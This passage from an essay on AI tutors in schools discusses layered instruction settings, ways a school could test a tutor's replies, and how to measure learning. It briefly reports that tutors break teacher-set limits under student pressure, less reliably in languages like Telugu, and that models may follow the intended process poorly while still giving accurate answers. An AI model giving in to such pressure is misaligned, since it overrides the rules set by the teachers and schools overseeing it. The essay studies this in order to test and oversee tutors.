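These designs can also be combined. A company could set a minimum for safety and honesty, a ministry could add the syllabus, a teacher could restrict help on a particular project, and the student could choose among what remained. The tutor would then ask about the purpose only when these settings left it unclear. OpenAI's ranking of instructions is already layered this way but has no separate level for a parent, teacher or ministry, so whoever builds the product has to decide whose instructions carry the developer's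 authority.

### What a school could measure

Before students use a tutor, a school could send it the photosynthesis request many times, with and without mentioning an exam or a country, to see which detail changes the reply. With 100 replies to each version, a difference of 20 percentage points in how often a type of reply appears would be hard to explain by chance, but a 5-point difference could easily be luck.

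This matters because a tutor can give a good reply for a bad reason. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) examined whether models apply an organization's policies when they make decisions. In one area, models were about equally accurate even though they differed widely in how well they followed the intended process. Likewise, one tutor may quiz the candidate because of the exam and another because of the word "China". Their replies look the same until the school tries both tutors with a Chinese student who has no exam.

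Where a teacher chooses the tutor's setting, the school should check how often the tutor breaks it under pressure from a student, in every language its students use. Models that withheld answers in English have been much less reliable at doing so in Telugu. Where students choose the mode themselves, the school could record how often and when they leave guided mode. Students who leave mostly in the hour before homework is due are probably avoiding effort, but if they leave mostly in the weeks before an exam, guided mode may be bad for revision.

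To measure learning, the school needs to test students without the tutor some weeks later, ideally with some classes chosen at random to use a different tutor setting. It should look separately at the results of students who started out weak and those who started out strong, because an average gain could hide a widening gap between them. Rojas describes a trial by Google DeepMind and its partners with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone. Over eight weeks, students using Guided Learning gained 0.258 standard deviations more in mathematics than the comparison group, but those who were already stronger benefited most.

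Published research can't replace these checks. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 papers with causal evidence on AI in education in November 2026, up from 20 in March. Only five of the new studies of AI for students took place in American schools, and the review warns against generalizing from them even within the United States. Schools in Oulu or Lanzhou have even less relevant evidence to use.

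Test scores also don't measure whether the tutor respects the people with a claim to decide its values. Besides asking students, parents and teachers which tutor replies they would want, the school could check whether students know who chose the tutor's settings and whom to tell if they disagree. It could then record how many students complained, how long they waited for an answer, and whether anyone changed the settings.
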